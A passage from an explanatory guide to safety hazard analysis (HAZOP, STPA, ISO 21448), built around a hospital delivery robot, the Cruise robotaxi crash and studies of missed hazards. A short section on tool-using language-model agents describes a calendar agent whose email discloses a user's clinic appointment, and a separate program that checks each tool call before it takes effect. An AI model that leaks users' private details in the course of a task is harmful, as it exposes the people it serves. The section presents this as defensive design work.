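The technique may also bias the list. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. This might help a safety team identify conditions in the surroundings that could trigger an accident, but the team might overlook the weakness in its own design that makes such a condition dangerous. To guard against this, the team could run a second round in which every reason must begin with "We decided" or "We forgot".

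### Imagining a harsher setting

A team can also imagine the system in a harsher setting, as Marron and colleagues did when they placed a hospital vehicle on a factory floor. For a car intended for a quiet modern suburb, they propose a narrow medieval alley full of tourists. The team should then look for difficulties with similar effects in the original setting, because the objects that cause them in the harsher one may have no counterpart there.

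Suppose the hospital robot worked on a ferry. The floor would tilt, which might make the team think of a lift that stops slightly out of level, or a trolley rolling down a ramp. In a railway station, people would rush for closing doors, as visitors might at the end of visiting hours. In an airport, security staff might treat an unattended box as a threat. A hospital guard could do the same if the robot stopped beside an exit with a sealed box, and might move it or clear the corridor.

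It makes sense to try several settings, each difficult in a different way. A battlefield has many dangers, but few would apply to a hospital ward, while another hospital might be too similar to add any new ones.

Marron and colleagues also propose mentally drafting a contract for the system's behaviour, with terms broad enough to cover unforeseen situations. A team that promises the robot will deliver "unless the route is obstructed" soon has to ask who decides what counts as an obstruction. If a queue of visitors counts, the robot could delay an urgent medicine by waiting behind people who would gladly have moved.

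### Searching for missing combinations

A team can also search for gaps in what it has already written down. Sinclair-Desgagné's method of examining the blanks in a table of objects and attributes uses formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that groups objects by the attributes they share. The following table covers three things the robot might meet at the lift:

| | Moves by itself | Fills the doorway | Reacts to the warning tone |
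|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | × | | × |
| Bed | | × | |
| Cleaning machine | × | | |

The analyst reverses the table, so that a cross now marks an attribute the object lacks. The next step is to find the "concepts" in the reversed table. A concept is a set of objects together with a set of attributes, where the objects are all those that lack every one of the attributes, and the attributes are all those that every one of the objects lacks. Apart from two trivial cases, this table has four:

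- Visitors and cleaning machines don't fill the doorway.
- Beds and cleaning machines don't react to the tone.
- Beds neither move by themselves nor react to the tone.
- Cleaning machines neither fill the doorway nor react to the tone.

For each concept, the team asks whether any part of it could prove false. A family gathered round a wheelchair could fill the doorway. A bed could move by itself if somebody forgot the brake, or if the hospital bought motorised beds. A new cleaning machine might stop when it detects a warning tone, leaving both machines waiting. The grouping encourages the team to look for one change that would affect several objects or attributes at once.

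If the original table has *n* blanks, the reversed table has at most 1.5 × 2^√(*n* + 1) − 1 concepts, which is about 1,600 for 100 blanks and 1.6 million for 400. Software can list the concepts, but people still have to judge which ones could matter, so the work can grow quickly. For a table small enough to fit on a whiteboard, reading the blanks one by one is probably easier.

### Who takes part and how long it takes

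A HAZOP team needs a leader who knows the technique and is independent of the design. Together, the other members should know how the system works and what happens around it. For the lift, the team could include a navigation engineer, a lift technician, a porter, a night nurse, a cleaner and a remote operator, with someone else taking notes. The porter and the cleaner may suggest more surprising causes than a second engineer would. The Bristol group struggled when it studied a search-and-rescue robot because none of the group's researchers or supervisors had enough experience of rescue work to judge the hazards.

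Menon and Rainer suggest that the leader take people through the guide words at first, then mostly take notes once the discussion gets going. That may suit a creative workshop, but in a long HAZOP somebody still has to make sure the team reaches the last guide word.

A full study will probably take several weeks, according to Teikari. If each of the robot's seven functions has three parts, 11 guide words produce 231 deviations. Discussing each one for ten minutes would take 38.5 hours, or 13 sessions of up to three hours. Several companies surveyed by Rushton and colleagues advised or required limiting the length of each session to prevent fatigue. The team could save time by starting with the functions that bring the robot closest to patients, but it should record which ones it has postponed.

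The team may also need to repeat part of the study after a change. Rushton and colleagues saw little evidence that larger modifications create larger threats. Replacing the lift's chime may take a technician ten minutes, but it could affect the robot more than repainting an entire floor.

### Signs of a poor study

If every cause in the record is a failed sensor, motor or cable, the team has probably treated HAZOP as a search for broken equipment. It should also ask what could cause each deviation when every part works as designed.

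A record that covers only normal deliveries is also suspect, because start-up, shutdown and maintenance are often more dangerous. Rushton and colleagues thought some companies' procedures dealt with them inadequately. For the robot, the missing cases might include restarting between floors after a power cut, or a technician pushing it by hand while it tries to steer.

Repeated causes are harder to interpret. HAZOP often leads to the same chain of events from several guide words, which gives the team a second chance to notice it. But the repetition makes meetings tedious, and Rushton and colleagues warn that people may lose interest in suggesting causes. If "software error" appears beside eight of the 11 words, the team has probably stopped looking for causes. The leader can ask which error the team means and what would have to happen in the lobby to expose it.

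A team that judges a deviation "not credible" should record why. "Not credible, because engineers always lock the lobby door" contains an assumption that somebody can check with the engineers. Without the reason, a later reader can't tell when the judgement has gone out of date. Some companies in the survey recorded only the deviations that required action, so a reviewer couldn't distinguish a deviation the team had examined and dismissed from one it had never discussed. A full record solves that problem, though Rushton and colleagues caution that a long record doesn't prove the study was effective. A team can fill in every row and still miss a cause or a consequence.

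## Analysing how control could fail with nothing broken

While a HAZOP team starts from what each function should do, analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) start from commands. They ask who or what can give each command, what information the decision rests on, and when the command would be dangerous. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that something should have kept the system within safe limits and didn't. This can happen even when every part works as specified.

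The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the method's manual, gives several examples. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. These signals were expected, but the software requirements didn't mention them, and the programmers had started the landing software early to spread the processor's workload. The software registered a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another example, a rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the device disabled them, and tow trucks had to pull them off.

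### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps. In the first, analysts list losses, meaning outcomes that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, and then the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital robot, the losses might be an injury and a patient going without medicine. The hazards might be that the robot moves too close to a person, blocks a route staff need in an emergency, or holds a medicine somebody is waiting for.

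Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards, without naming parts of the system in them. "Brake failure", for example, is a cause of a hazard, and analysts who list it as a hazard may overlook other causes. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "The robot must not block a route that staff need in an emergency."

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Commands go down the page and feedback comes up. The robot's might contain these controllers:

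| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Routes, hours and rules for the remote operator | Incident reports, delivery times |
| Remote operator | "Resume", "reroute", "stop" | Camera view, reported position, alarms |
| Navigation computer | "Drive", "turn", "stop" | Laser scanner, bumper, wheel rotation |
| Ward staff | "Stop", by pressing a button on the robot | What they can see and hear |

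The diagram alone can expose a flaw. In this example, a nurse can stop the robot to free a patient's sleeve from a wheel, and the remote operator can tell it to resume without knowing why it stopped. An arrow means only that a controller can send a command. The operator may be too busy with another robot to send it, or the wheels may slip when the computer brakes.

### When "stop" is unsafe

In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a certain context. A command can be unsafe in four ways: a controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too short or too long a time. For the navigation computer's command "stop", the analysts might write:

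| How "stop" is unsafe | Contexts |
|---|---|
| Withheld | A porter is kneeling in the robot's path to pick up some keys. A patient's drip line has caught on the robot. |
| Given | The robot is across the door of a room where a patient needs resuscitation. It is standing in a fire door that has to close. |
| Mistimed | Too late: the robot is rolling down a ramp towards somebody on crutches. Too early: it stops for a bed before it has moved out of the bed's way. |
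| Wrong duration | Too short: a patient who felt faint is still leaning on it. Too long: the corridor cleared an hour ago, and the box contains insulin. |

In four of these eight contexts, stopping causes the hazard. If the command also sets a braking force, the analysts should consider both too little force and too much. For example, a hard stop on a ramp might tip the robot over.

Each entry needs a context, because a command that was always unsafe would never be in the design. The context has to describe the actual conditions, even if the controller's data indicate something else. An entry belongs in the analysis even when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may not work. The bumper might stop the robot when it touches the kneeling porter, but the designers would still want the robot to stop before then.

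### Working back from a mistaken picture

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, or obey an unsafe command from another controller. It may also have a mistaken process model, which is its stored picture of the thing it controls and the surroundings. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.

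Leveson and Thomas analyse a case in which an aircraft's automatic brakes don't come on after landing. They look for false entries in the brake controller's process model that would make not braking seem correct. One is that the aircraft has already stopped. They then look for feedback that could produce this entry, and find that the measured wheel speed may briefly fall to zero while the anti-skid system is working. Another false entry is that the aircraft is still in the air. The controller could record this if the wheels skim over a wet runway without spinning up, or if a crosswind landing causes the sensors to give conflicting readings about whether the aircraft is on the ground.

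This method can guard against events that nobody has named. Suppose the robot's process model shows a clear corridor when there is a hazard in it. The scanner may have received no reflection because of clear glass, black cloth, an open shaft or an object below the beam. The designers can require the robot to detect the floor ahead before it drives on, so that a missing reflection no longer counts as a clear path. That rule would also cover an object nobody has invented yet, provided it hides the floor from the sensor. It wouldn't cover a sheet of plastic laid over a hole, which the sensor might register as floor.

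Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that STPA can identify early in development "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. They also report that it found more causes than older methods, including HAZOP, in many comparisons. The reasoning above makes the first claim plausible, but that reasoning depends on analysts knowing how the sensors work. An analyst who didn't know that unfolding the legs disturbed the lander's sensors would have had to guess it.

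### From one command to a design requirement

One entry in the table is the robot stopping across the door of a room where a patient needs resuscitation. In a possible loss scenario, a patient has a cardiac arrest as the robot is passing the room. The resuscitation team runs towards the robot with a trolley. The scanner detects them correctly, and the navigation computer stops the robot, as it does whenever somebody approaches fast. The robot comes to rest across the door. Its map marks the spot as ordinary corridor, and the alarm went to the team's pagers but not to the robot.

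Nothing is broken, but the team's arrival leaves the robot in their way. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a process model can go wrong: the information is false, the controller misreads or ignores it, it comes late or not at all, or the design never provided it. The last applies here. They also warn against listing single causes such as "missing alarm signal", because such a list doesn't show how several causes combine.

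The designers could connect the robot to the alarm, but an alarm might come too late or indicate the wrong room. They might prefer a requirement that works without the alarm: "The robot must not stop within 1.5 metres of a patient's door unless it would otherwise hit somebody. If it does stop there, it must clear the doorway within three seconds." The team can test this by running at the robot with a trolley.

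The requirement adds a new command, "clear the doorway", which needs the same analysis. Giving this command would be unsafe while a fallen person is lying against the robot's wheels, so the designers have to add a condition about people close to the robot and then find out whether its sensors can detect them there.

### The Cruise crash

A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made this kind of movement in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from reports by a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which both investigated the crash for Cruise.

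The taxi was travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her. It stopped 1.78 seconds later, then began to move again after about a twentieth of a second. It dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and might have continued for as much as 100 feet if its software had not detected that a wheel was slipping. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already moving again.

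Exponent found no hardware or software failure. After its collision detection wrongly registered a side impact, the taxi carried out a manoeuvre meant to make things safer, leaving the traffic lane to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi could have made an emergency stop in place, and that it also failed to identify that it was already in the kerbside lane.

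Suppose an analyst had examined the command "pull over after a collision" a year earlier. Not giving the command is unsafe if the taxi is standing in fast traffic or blocking a fire engine. Giving it is unsafe if somebody is under the taxi or a passenger is climbing out. The command comes too early if nobody has yet established where the injured people are, and it lasts too long if the taxi keeps moving after a wheel begins to slip on something.

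An analyst would probably have thought of a person under the taxi, since being run over is an ordinary result of being hit by a car. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have been expected to track the pedestrian through the first collision, but the analyst wouldn't have had to imagine how the person got there. The command is equally dangerous if a cyclist falls under the taxi or a child crawls under it after a ball.

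The fourth step would have been at least as useful. The analyst would have asked what could cause the process model to still contain "nobody is under the taxi" when somebody was. The taxi's body blocked the laser sensors' view of the area close to it, and the software relied on what it had been tracking just before the impact to diagnose it. An engineer could have found that blind area from a drawing of the sensors. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as a person.

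This analysis is much easier to write after the crash. An analyst in 2022 would have had a long list of contexts and no way of knowing that this one mattered most. Stopping in place also looked bad, because critics had been complaining about stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic and emergency services. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. The taxi was apparently designed to stay put after some collisions, so its developers may well have recognised that moving could be dangerous, but relied too heavily on the taxi's classification of the impact.

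The public record can't settle the matter. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities regulator, and Exponent's report both exclude the company's safety processes. A fair test would be to give the old design to analysts who had never heard of the crash. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts using STPA have found the causes of other accidents this way.

Koopman concludes that the vehicle should be designed to move only when the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. He thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified even if it holds up traffic. The remote assistant then becomes a controller and needs good feedback. Three minutes after the Cruise crash, the taxi sent its assistants a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging.

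### Adding scenarios for ISO 21448

ISO 21448, titled "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), suggests using STPA to find functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. But the standard and STPA use different terms, and STPA has no procedure for specifying the scenarios in which a command might be unsafe. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues), a study led from the German Aerospace Center, matches the terms and adds the missing steps. Its example is an automated people mover approaching a bus stop in Braunschweig.

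| ISO 21448 | STPA | At the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss, limited to physical injury | The vehicle injures somebody |
| Hazard | Hazard | It is too close to a person |
| Scenario condition | Context of the unsafe control action | A passenger is waiting |
| Hazardous behaviour | Unsafe control action of the whole vehicle | It leaves its lane and drives over the kerb |
| Triggering condition | One kind of causal factor | Snow covers the kerb |
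| Functional insufficiency | Another kind of causal factor | The design doesn't allow for a covered kerb |

The fourth row holds only for vehicle-level commands. A message from one computer to another can be an unsafe control action in STPA, but it isn't yet hazardous behaviour in ISO's sense.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues add two steps before the usual analysis. In the first, the team specifies the intended behaviour as a graph. The graph links observable conditions, such as a bus stop sign and a pedestrian's distance from it, to inferred facts, such as "somebody is waiting", and links those facts to a manoeuvre, in this case "keep lane and stop".

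In the second step, the team applies keywords to each point in the graph, much as in HAZOP. Applying "provided incorrectly" to the manoeuvre describes a vehicle that leaves its lane and mounts the pavement. Applying "not provided" to the bus stop's validity describes a vehicle that stops where there is no valid stop, and a driver behind may run into it. The team turns each hazardous behaviour into an unsafe control action and continues with STPA. For every loss scenario, the team must then name at least one triggering condition and at least one functional insufficiency.

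In the hospital robot's doorway scenario, the triggering condition is a team running towards the robot outside a patient's room. The insufficiency is that the specification treats every part of the corridor floor as an equally good place to stop. Separating the two helps the designers see that they can change the specification even though they can't prevent cardiac arrests.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues use the deliberately simple bus stop example to show how the steps fit together, not that they would work on a whole city. Their graph can help analysts choose which contexts to examine, but somebody has to think of snow before the analysis can include it as a triggering condition.

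### Agents that use tools

A language model acting as an agent issues commands by calling tools such as email, databases and web browsers. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent's email to the colleague then discloses the appointment, even though each tool has worked as designed.

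The adapted method begins with the people affected, including those who never use the agent, and what each of them values. The user values privacy and the colleague values timely notice, so a leak and a late message are both losses. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss. Three of the four types of unsafe command apply easily to the agent's emails. The agent could fail to send an email after moving a meeting, include something the recipient shouldn't know, or send the email before the calendar has accepted the change. The fourth type concerns duration, so it doesn't apply to a single email.

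Doshi and colleagues turn the resulting requirements into rules that a separate program could enforce by checking every tool call before it takes effect. The program would block some calls, require others, allow some without confirmation, and refer doubtful ones to the user. One rule treats the details of every event as private to the people attending it. The colleague isn't attending the clinic, so nothing about the appointment may go into the email. The rule works even if the language model fails to recognise that the appointment is sensitive. It would also protect a job interview or a visit to a divorce lawyer without anyone having to list them.

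Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. Once the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This result applies only to the model, as they had not yet built the program that would check real tool calls. That program's protection would depend on correct labels, because the rules would let private data through if a tool marked it as public.

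The same analysis applies to the agent that reorders stock for the hospital pharmacy. The command "place order" is unsafe when an identical order is already on its way. The agent might give that command because the supplier's website timed out after accepting the first order, leaving no confirmation in the agent's records. The designers could require the agent to search for an order with the same reference number before trying again.

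*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a language-model agent working inside an AI company and concludes that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

### Effort, diagrams, contexts and probabilities

If the robot's four controllers have five commands each, and each command can be unsafe in four ways, the analysts have 80 cells to consider. Several contexts may belong in one cell, and each entry can lead to several loss scenarios. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Google judged that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The effort may therefore be worthwhile, but a small manufacturer might not have two engineers to spare. The analysts can save time by starting with the worst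 losses.

Beginners may also get stuck on the fourth step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

The analysis depends on the control diagram, which doesn't normally show which things are physically close together. If the robot parks with its warm battery beside an oxygen cylinder, no command or feedback passes between them, so the diagram has no arrow for the analyst to examine. A survey of the surroundings, like the one for the lift lobby, is more likely to find the cylinder. Leveson and Thomas aren't very worried about some errors in the diagram. If an analyst draws a command as feedback by mistake, the same problem should turn up later as missing or late feedback. Leaving out a controller is probably more serious. If the diagram omits the porters who push the robot aside when it is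 in the way, the analyst won't ask what happens when they push it towards the stairs.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". That completeness covers the ways a command can be wrong, but not the contexts that make it wrong. Analysts have to supply what follows "while" in "The computer gives 'stop' while...", and they can overlook the fire door as easily in STPA as in any other method. The six layers, the HAZOP guide words and conversations with staff such as a porter can help them identify these contexts.

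STPA also deliberately leaves out probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before the detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. They have seen real projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when analysts could have used STPA to give reasonable accounts of how they would occur. Analysts can rank their findings by how severe the losses would be, but not by how often those losses will happen.

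A team following ISO 21448 still has to show that the residual risk is low enough, so it needs figures from elsewhere. If the hospital's resuscitation team answers 150 calls a year, and the robot is outside the right door during one call in 500, the robot and the team will meet about once every three years. The hospital can count the calls from its records, but it would have to log where the robot goes to find out how often it is outside the right door during a call.

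## How many hazards the analyses find and miss

The record of a HAZOP or STPA study lists only the hazards the analysts thought of, so it can't show how many they missed. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing one team's list with another team's, with the results of a different method, or with later accidents. None of these comparisons can show how many hazards were missed in total, because nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real system.

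### Two contractors and one requirement

Organisations seldom pay two teams to analyse the same system, but the UK Ministry of Defence was able to compare two analyses because two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes the comparison. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. They spent almost the same amount of time, 344 and 350 hours, on three tasks that included drawing up the initial list of hazards.

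One independent safety auditor compared the contractors' lists halfway through the assessment phase, and another compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

Matching the entries took judgement. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" look equivalent, but the second could also mean that the noise reveals a unit's position to an enemy. One contractor wrote "Human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment and inadequate training and technical manuals. Some entries had no match. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation, though neither hazard is obscure.

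At the halfway point, Contractor 1 had identified 45 hazards and Contractor 2 had identified 33, with 22 on both lists. Contractor 1 had found two-thirds of Contractor 2's hazards, and Contractor 2 had found about half of Contractor 1's. By the end, they had 40 and 41 hazards respectively, with 35 in common, and each had found more than 85% of the other's.

Some of the early disagreement arose because the contractors had designed different equipment, so a hazard in one design might not exist in the other. The second auditor may also have matched entries more generously than the first, which would have inflated the later agreement. The ministry still used the comparison to tell the winning contractor about hazards it might have omitted.

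The contractors also disagreed about how serious the shared hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design's use of more toxic materials. A team that uses severity ratings to decide what to fix should still check them as carefully as the list of hazards.

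### Estimating what both teams missed

Caseley and colleagues used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many hazards neither contractor had found. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Suppose a biologist tags 20 fish, returns them to a lake and later catches 30, of which 15 have tags. Half of the later catch is tagged, so the 20 tagged fish are probably about half of a population of about 40.

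For hazards, one team's list takes the place of the tagged fish and the other team's list takes the place of the later catch:

estimated total = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / number shared

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of hazards on the two lists. The calculation for the contractors is:

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
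| Estimated total | 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 | 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |

The final figures imply that the contractors had missed about one hazard between them, which is hard to believe. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If some hazards are obvious and others obscure, both teams will find the obvious ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimated total too low.

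A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a system has 100 obvious hazards, of which each team finds 80%, and 100 obscure ones, of which each team finds 10%. Each list will have about 90 entries. About 64 obvious hazards and one obscure hazard will be on both lists, so the formula gives 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. The teams have found 115 different hazards and would conclude that they had missed about ten, when they had actually missed 85.

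Shared training makes this worse. The two contractors may well have overlooked the same hazards, because they used the same kinds of method, followed the same standard and drew on similar projects. If two teams studying the hospital robot both forget that a scanner has a magnetic field, comparing their lists will not reveal the omission.

The estimate can also be too high. If an auditor fails to recognise that two differently worded entries describe the same hazard, or if the designs differ, the overlap shrinks and the total rises. But an estimate that is too low is more dangerous, because it may persuade a team to stop looking. It is safest to treat a high estimate as a reason to continue and to give a low one little weight. (Good-Turing estimation, explained later, addresses a similar question using how often each kind of event has appeared in the data.)

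### Checking an analysis against other methods and real accidents

Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, measured reliability, coverage and validity. Reliability is the share of all hazards found in an experiment that one analyst or team found. Coverage is the share of the hazards a method is meant to find that it did find, with other methods used to identify the ones it missed. Validity is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method had identified.

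Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP had a coverage of 89% and a validity of 71%. Reliability reached 100% in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50% when the comparison included the events leading up to possible accidents and the permanent conditions that made them more likely. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so a hospital shouldn't assume that one very experienced consultant can replace a second team.

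Suokas attributes many of the omissions to the way analysts search. HAZOP guides their search, but it is closer to a set of rules of thumb than to an algorithm guaranteed to find every hazard.

### A distillation plant in Denmark

A much lower figure for HAZOP comes from a Danish chemical plant that separated methanol from another product. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, applied several methods in turn while the company designed and built it. They identified about 200 significant sources of hazard from the drawings and procedures:

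| After this step | Share of the hazards found so far |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 99% |
| Hazard tree | 99.5% |
| Checks by the safety officer | 100% |

In action error analysis, analysts go through each step in the operating procedure and consider what happens if the operator does it too early, too late, to the wrong object, or not at all. Three people spent 20 minutes using the hazard tree, a structured checklist based on about 2,000 accidents, and found one hazard they had overlooked.

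HAZOP probably performed better than the table suggests. The operating procedures did not exist when the team did the HAZOP, and the plant worked in batches, so what counted as normal changed from one step to the next. The team spent three times as long in meetings on action error analysis as on HAZOP. HAZOP also came first, so nobody knows how many of its findings the team would have made using action error analysis alone. The result therefore supports adding a second method more strongly than it supports dropping HAZOP.

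Engineers found about 20 more hazards only when they inspected and started the finished plant. Counting these, the desk analyses had found about 90% of the hazards. That figure assumes that none remained undiscovered, but Taylor and colleagues wrote immediately after the plant started up. They acknowledged that only several years of operation would show how well the analysis had worked.

The late discoveries help show what a desk analysis misses. Some were details missing from the drawings, such as a drain that would have splashed the operator with hot water. Sunlight made the controller's display unreadable. Another discovery involved a weighing machine meant to prevent overfilling. It stopped the flow when its pointer passed 100 kg, but the liquid left in the pipe moved the pointer on to 107 kg. If the operator then pressed the button again, the flow would restart, and the machine would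 not stop it because the pointer was already past 100 kg.

The most serious late discovery was that a single electronic fault could open the valve under the heated vessel and release boiling methanol. The team had identified this general problem months earlier, but the sheet recording what to do about it was ambiguous, and a partial fix had made the problem seem solved. Taylor and colleagues recommend analysing each solution again. For the hospital robot, that would mean analysing any new command, such as "clear the doorway", again after somebody has written its software.

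### Do analyses miss half of the important scenarios?

*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) gives a more pessimistic figure from process safety engineering. It reports that when researchers check after an incident whether anyone had predicted the scenario, they commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. The paper's summary attributes this to "various studies over the years" without naming any.

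In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They judged that four methods, including HAZOP and action error analysis, would have identified 55% of the contributing factors. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' mistaken beliefs about the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

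This resembles the "half" claim, but no citation connects the two, and Suokas and Pyy judged what the methods would have found if applied, rather than what real teams had recorded before the incidents. A judge who already knows how an accident happened may more easily believe that a method would have revealed the cause. But a real team might have known things about its plant that the judges did not.

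Accident records can also exaggerate the share of hazards that analysts miss, because precautions prevent some of the accidents that known hazards would have caused. Suppose a team finds 90 of 100 equally likely scenarios, and its precautions prevent eight out of nine of the accidents that those 90 would have caused. The 90 known scenarios will then cause as many accidents as the ten missed ones. An investigator who examined only the accidents would find that half came from missed scenarios, although the team missed only a tenth of the scenarios. Hindsight studies can therefore help explain why accidents still happen, but they can't measure the share of all hazards that analysts overlook.

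Incident investigations suggest that overlooked hazards matter. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor cites a review of 21 major incidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated between 1998 and 2008. The incidents killed 39 people and injured 282. The most frequent contributing factor was failure to identify a credible cause during the hazard analysis.

Figures from outside the process industry also vary widely. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* gives maximum identification levels of 89.9% for a nuclear project, 72.8% for a railway project and 66.5% for one that combined railway and general construction. Averaging such figures would not give a reliable estimate for a hospital robot, because they measure different things and most depend on a total number of hazards that the researchers had to estimate or assume.

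### The case for STPA

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has outperformed older methods in every comparison while using fewer resources. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) points out that the handbook gives no direct references for these claims.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises several published comparisons. In one, of an unmanned Japanese spacecraft that carries supplies to the International Space Station, analysts using STPA found all the causes in the original fault tree analysis and added others, including some in the software and in the way the system fitted together. In another, of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, analysts using STPA identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official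 documents. But Sulaman and colleagues note that people who had helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons between STPA and methods that start from component failures.

An experiment with students avoids that problem. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group applied three methods, each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The methods were STPA; fault tree analysis (FTA), in which analysts work backwards from an accident to combinations of causes; and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they consider how each component could fail and what would follow. The students had to list safety requirements for the software.

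| Average per task | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the top row "recall", which usually means the share of the right answers found. But the three averages add up to 100%, so they appear to be each method's share of all the requirements the groups wrote, counting a requirement once for each group that reported it. The 44% doesn't mean that students using STPA found 44% of the requirements the software needed. The experiment also didn't compare the students' lists with one prepared by experts.

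STPA's advantage was statistically significant. The extra time doesn't fully explain it, since students using STPA also reported slightly more per minute than those using FMEA. The comparison used nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis. It supports trying STPA with beginners, but gives little idea of how large the advantage would be among professionals.

### Results that show little difference

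Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that warns a driver of an impending collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. Another, who had not seen the results, then analysed it with FMEA. The two researchers took roughly the same time and reported 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA.

The overlap was only partial. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards corresponded to 11 of the STPA hazards, because two of the STPA entries each covered two from FMEA. That leaves eight hazards found only with FMEA and 11 found only with STPA. (The paper's text gives nine for STPA, apparently by subtracting 13 from 22, but its list of matches shows 11.)

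Merging the duplicate entries leaves 30 different hazards, with 22 on the STPA list, 19 on the FMEA list and 11 on both. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 38, so the combined list may have missed about eight. The estimate is rough, because methods that direct attention to different things tend to find fewer of the same hazards, which raises the estimate.

FMEA and STPA found similar types of hazard. FMEA found software hazards too, although advocates of STPA have argued that older methods can't. STPA identified causes in more detail, particularly for missing or delayed messages between components. Neither analyst found any hazard classed as human error, perhaps because the driver had little to do in this system. Only one person used each method, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person.

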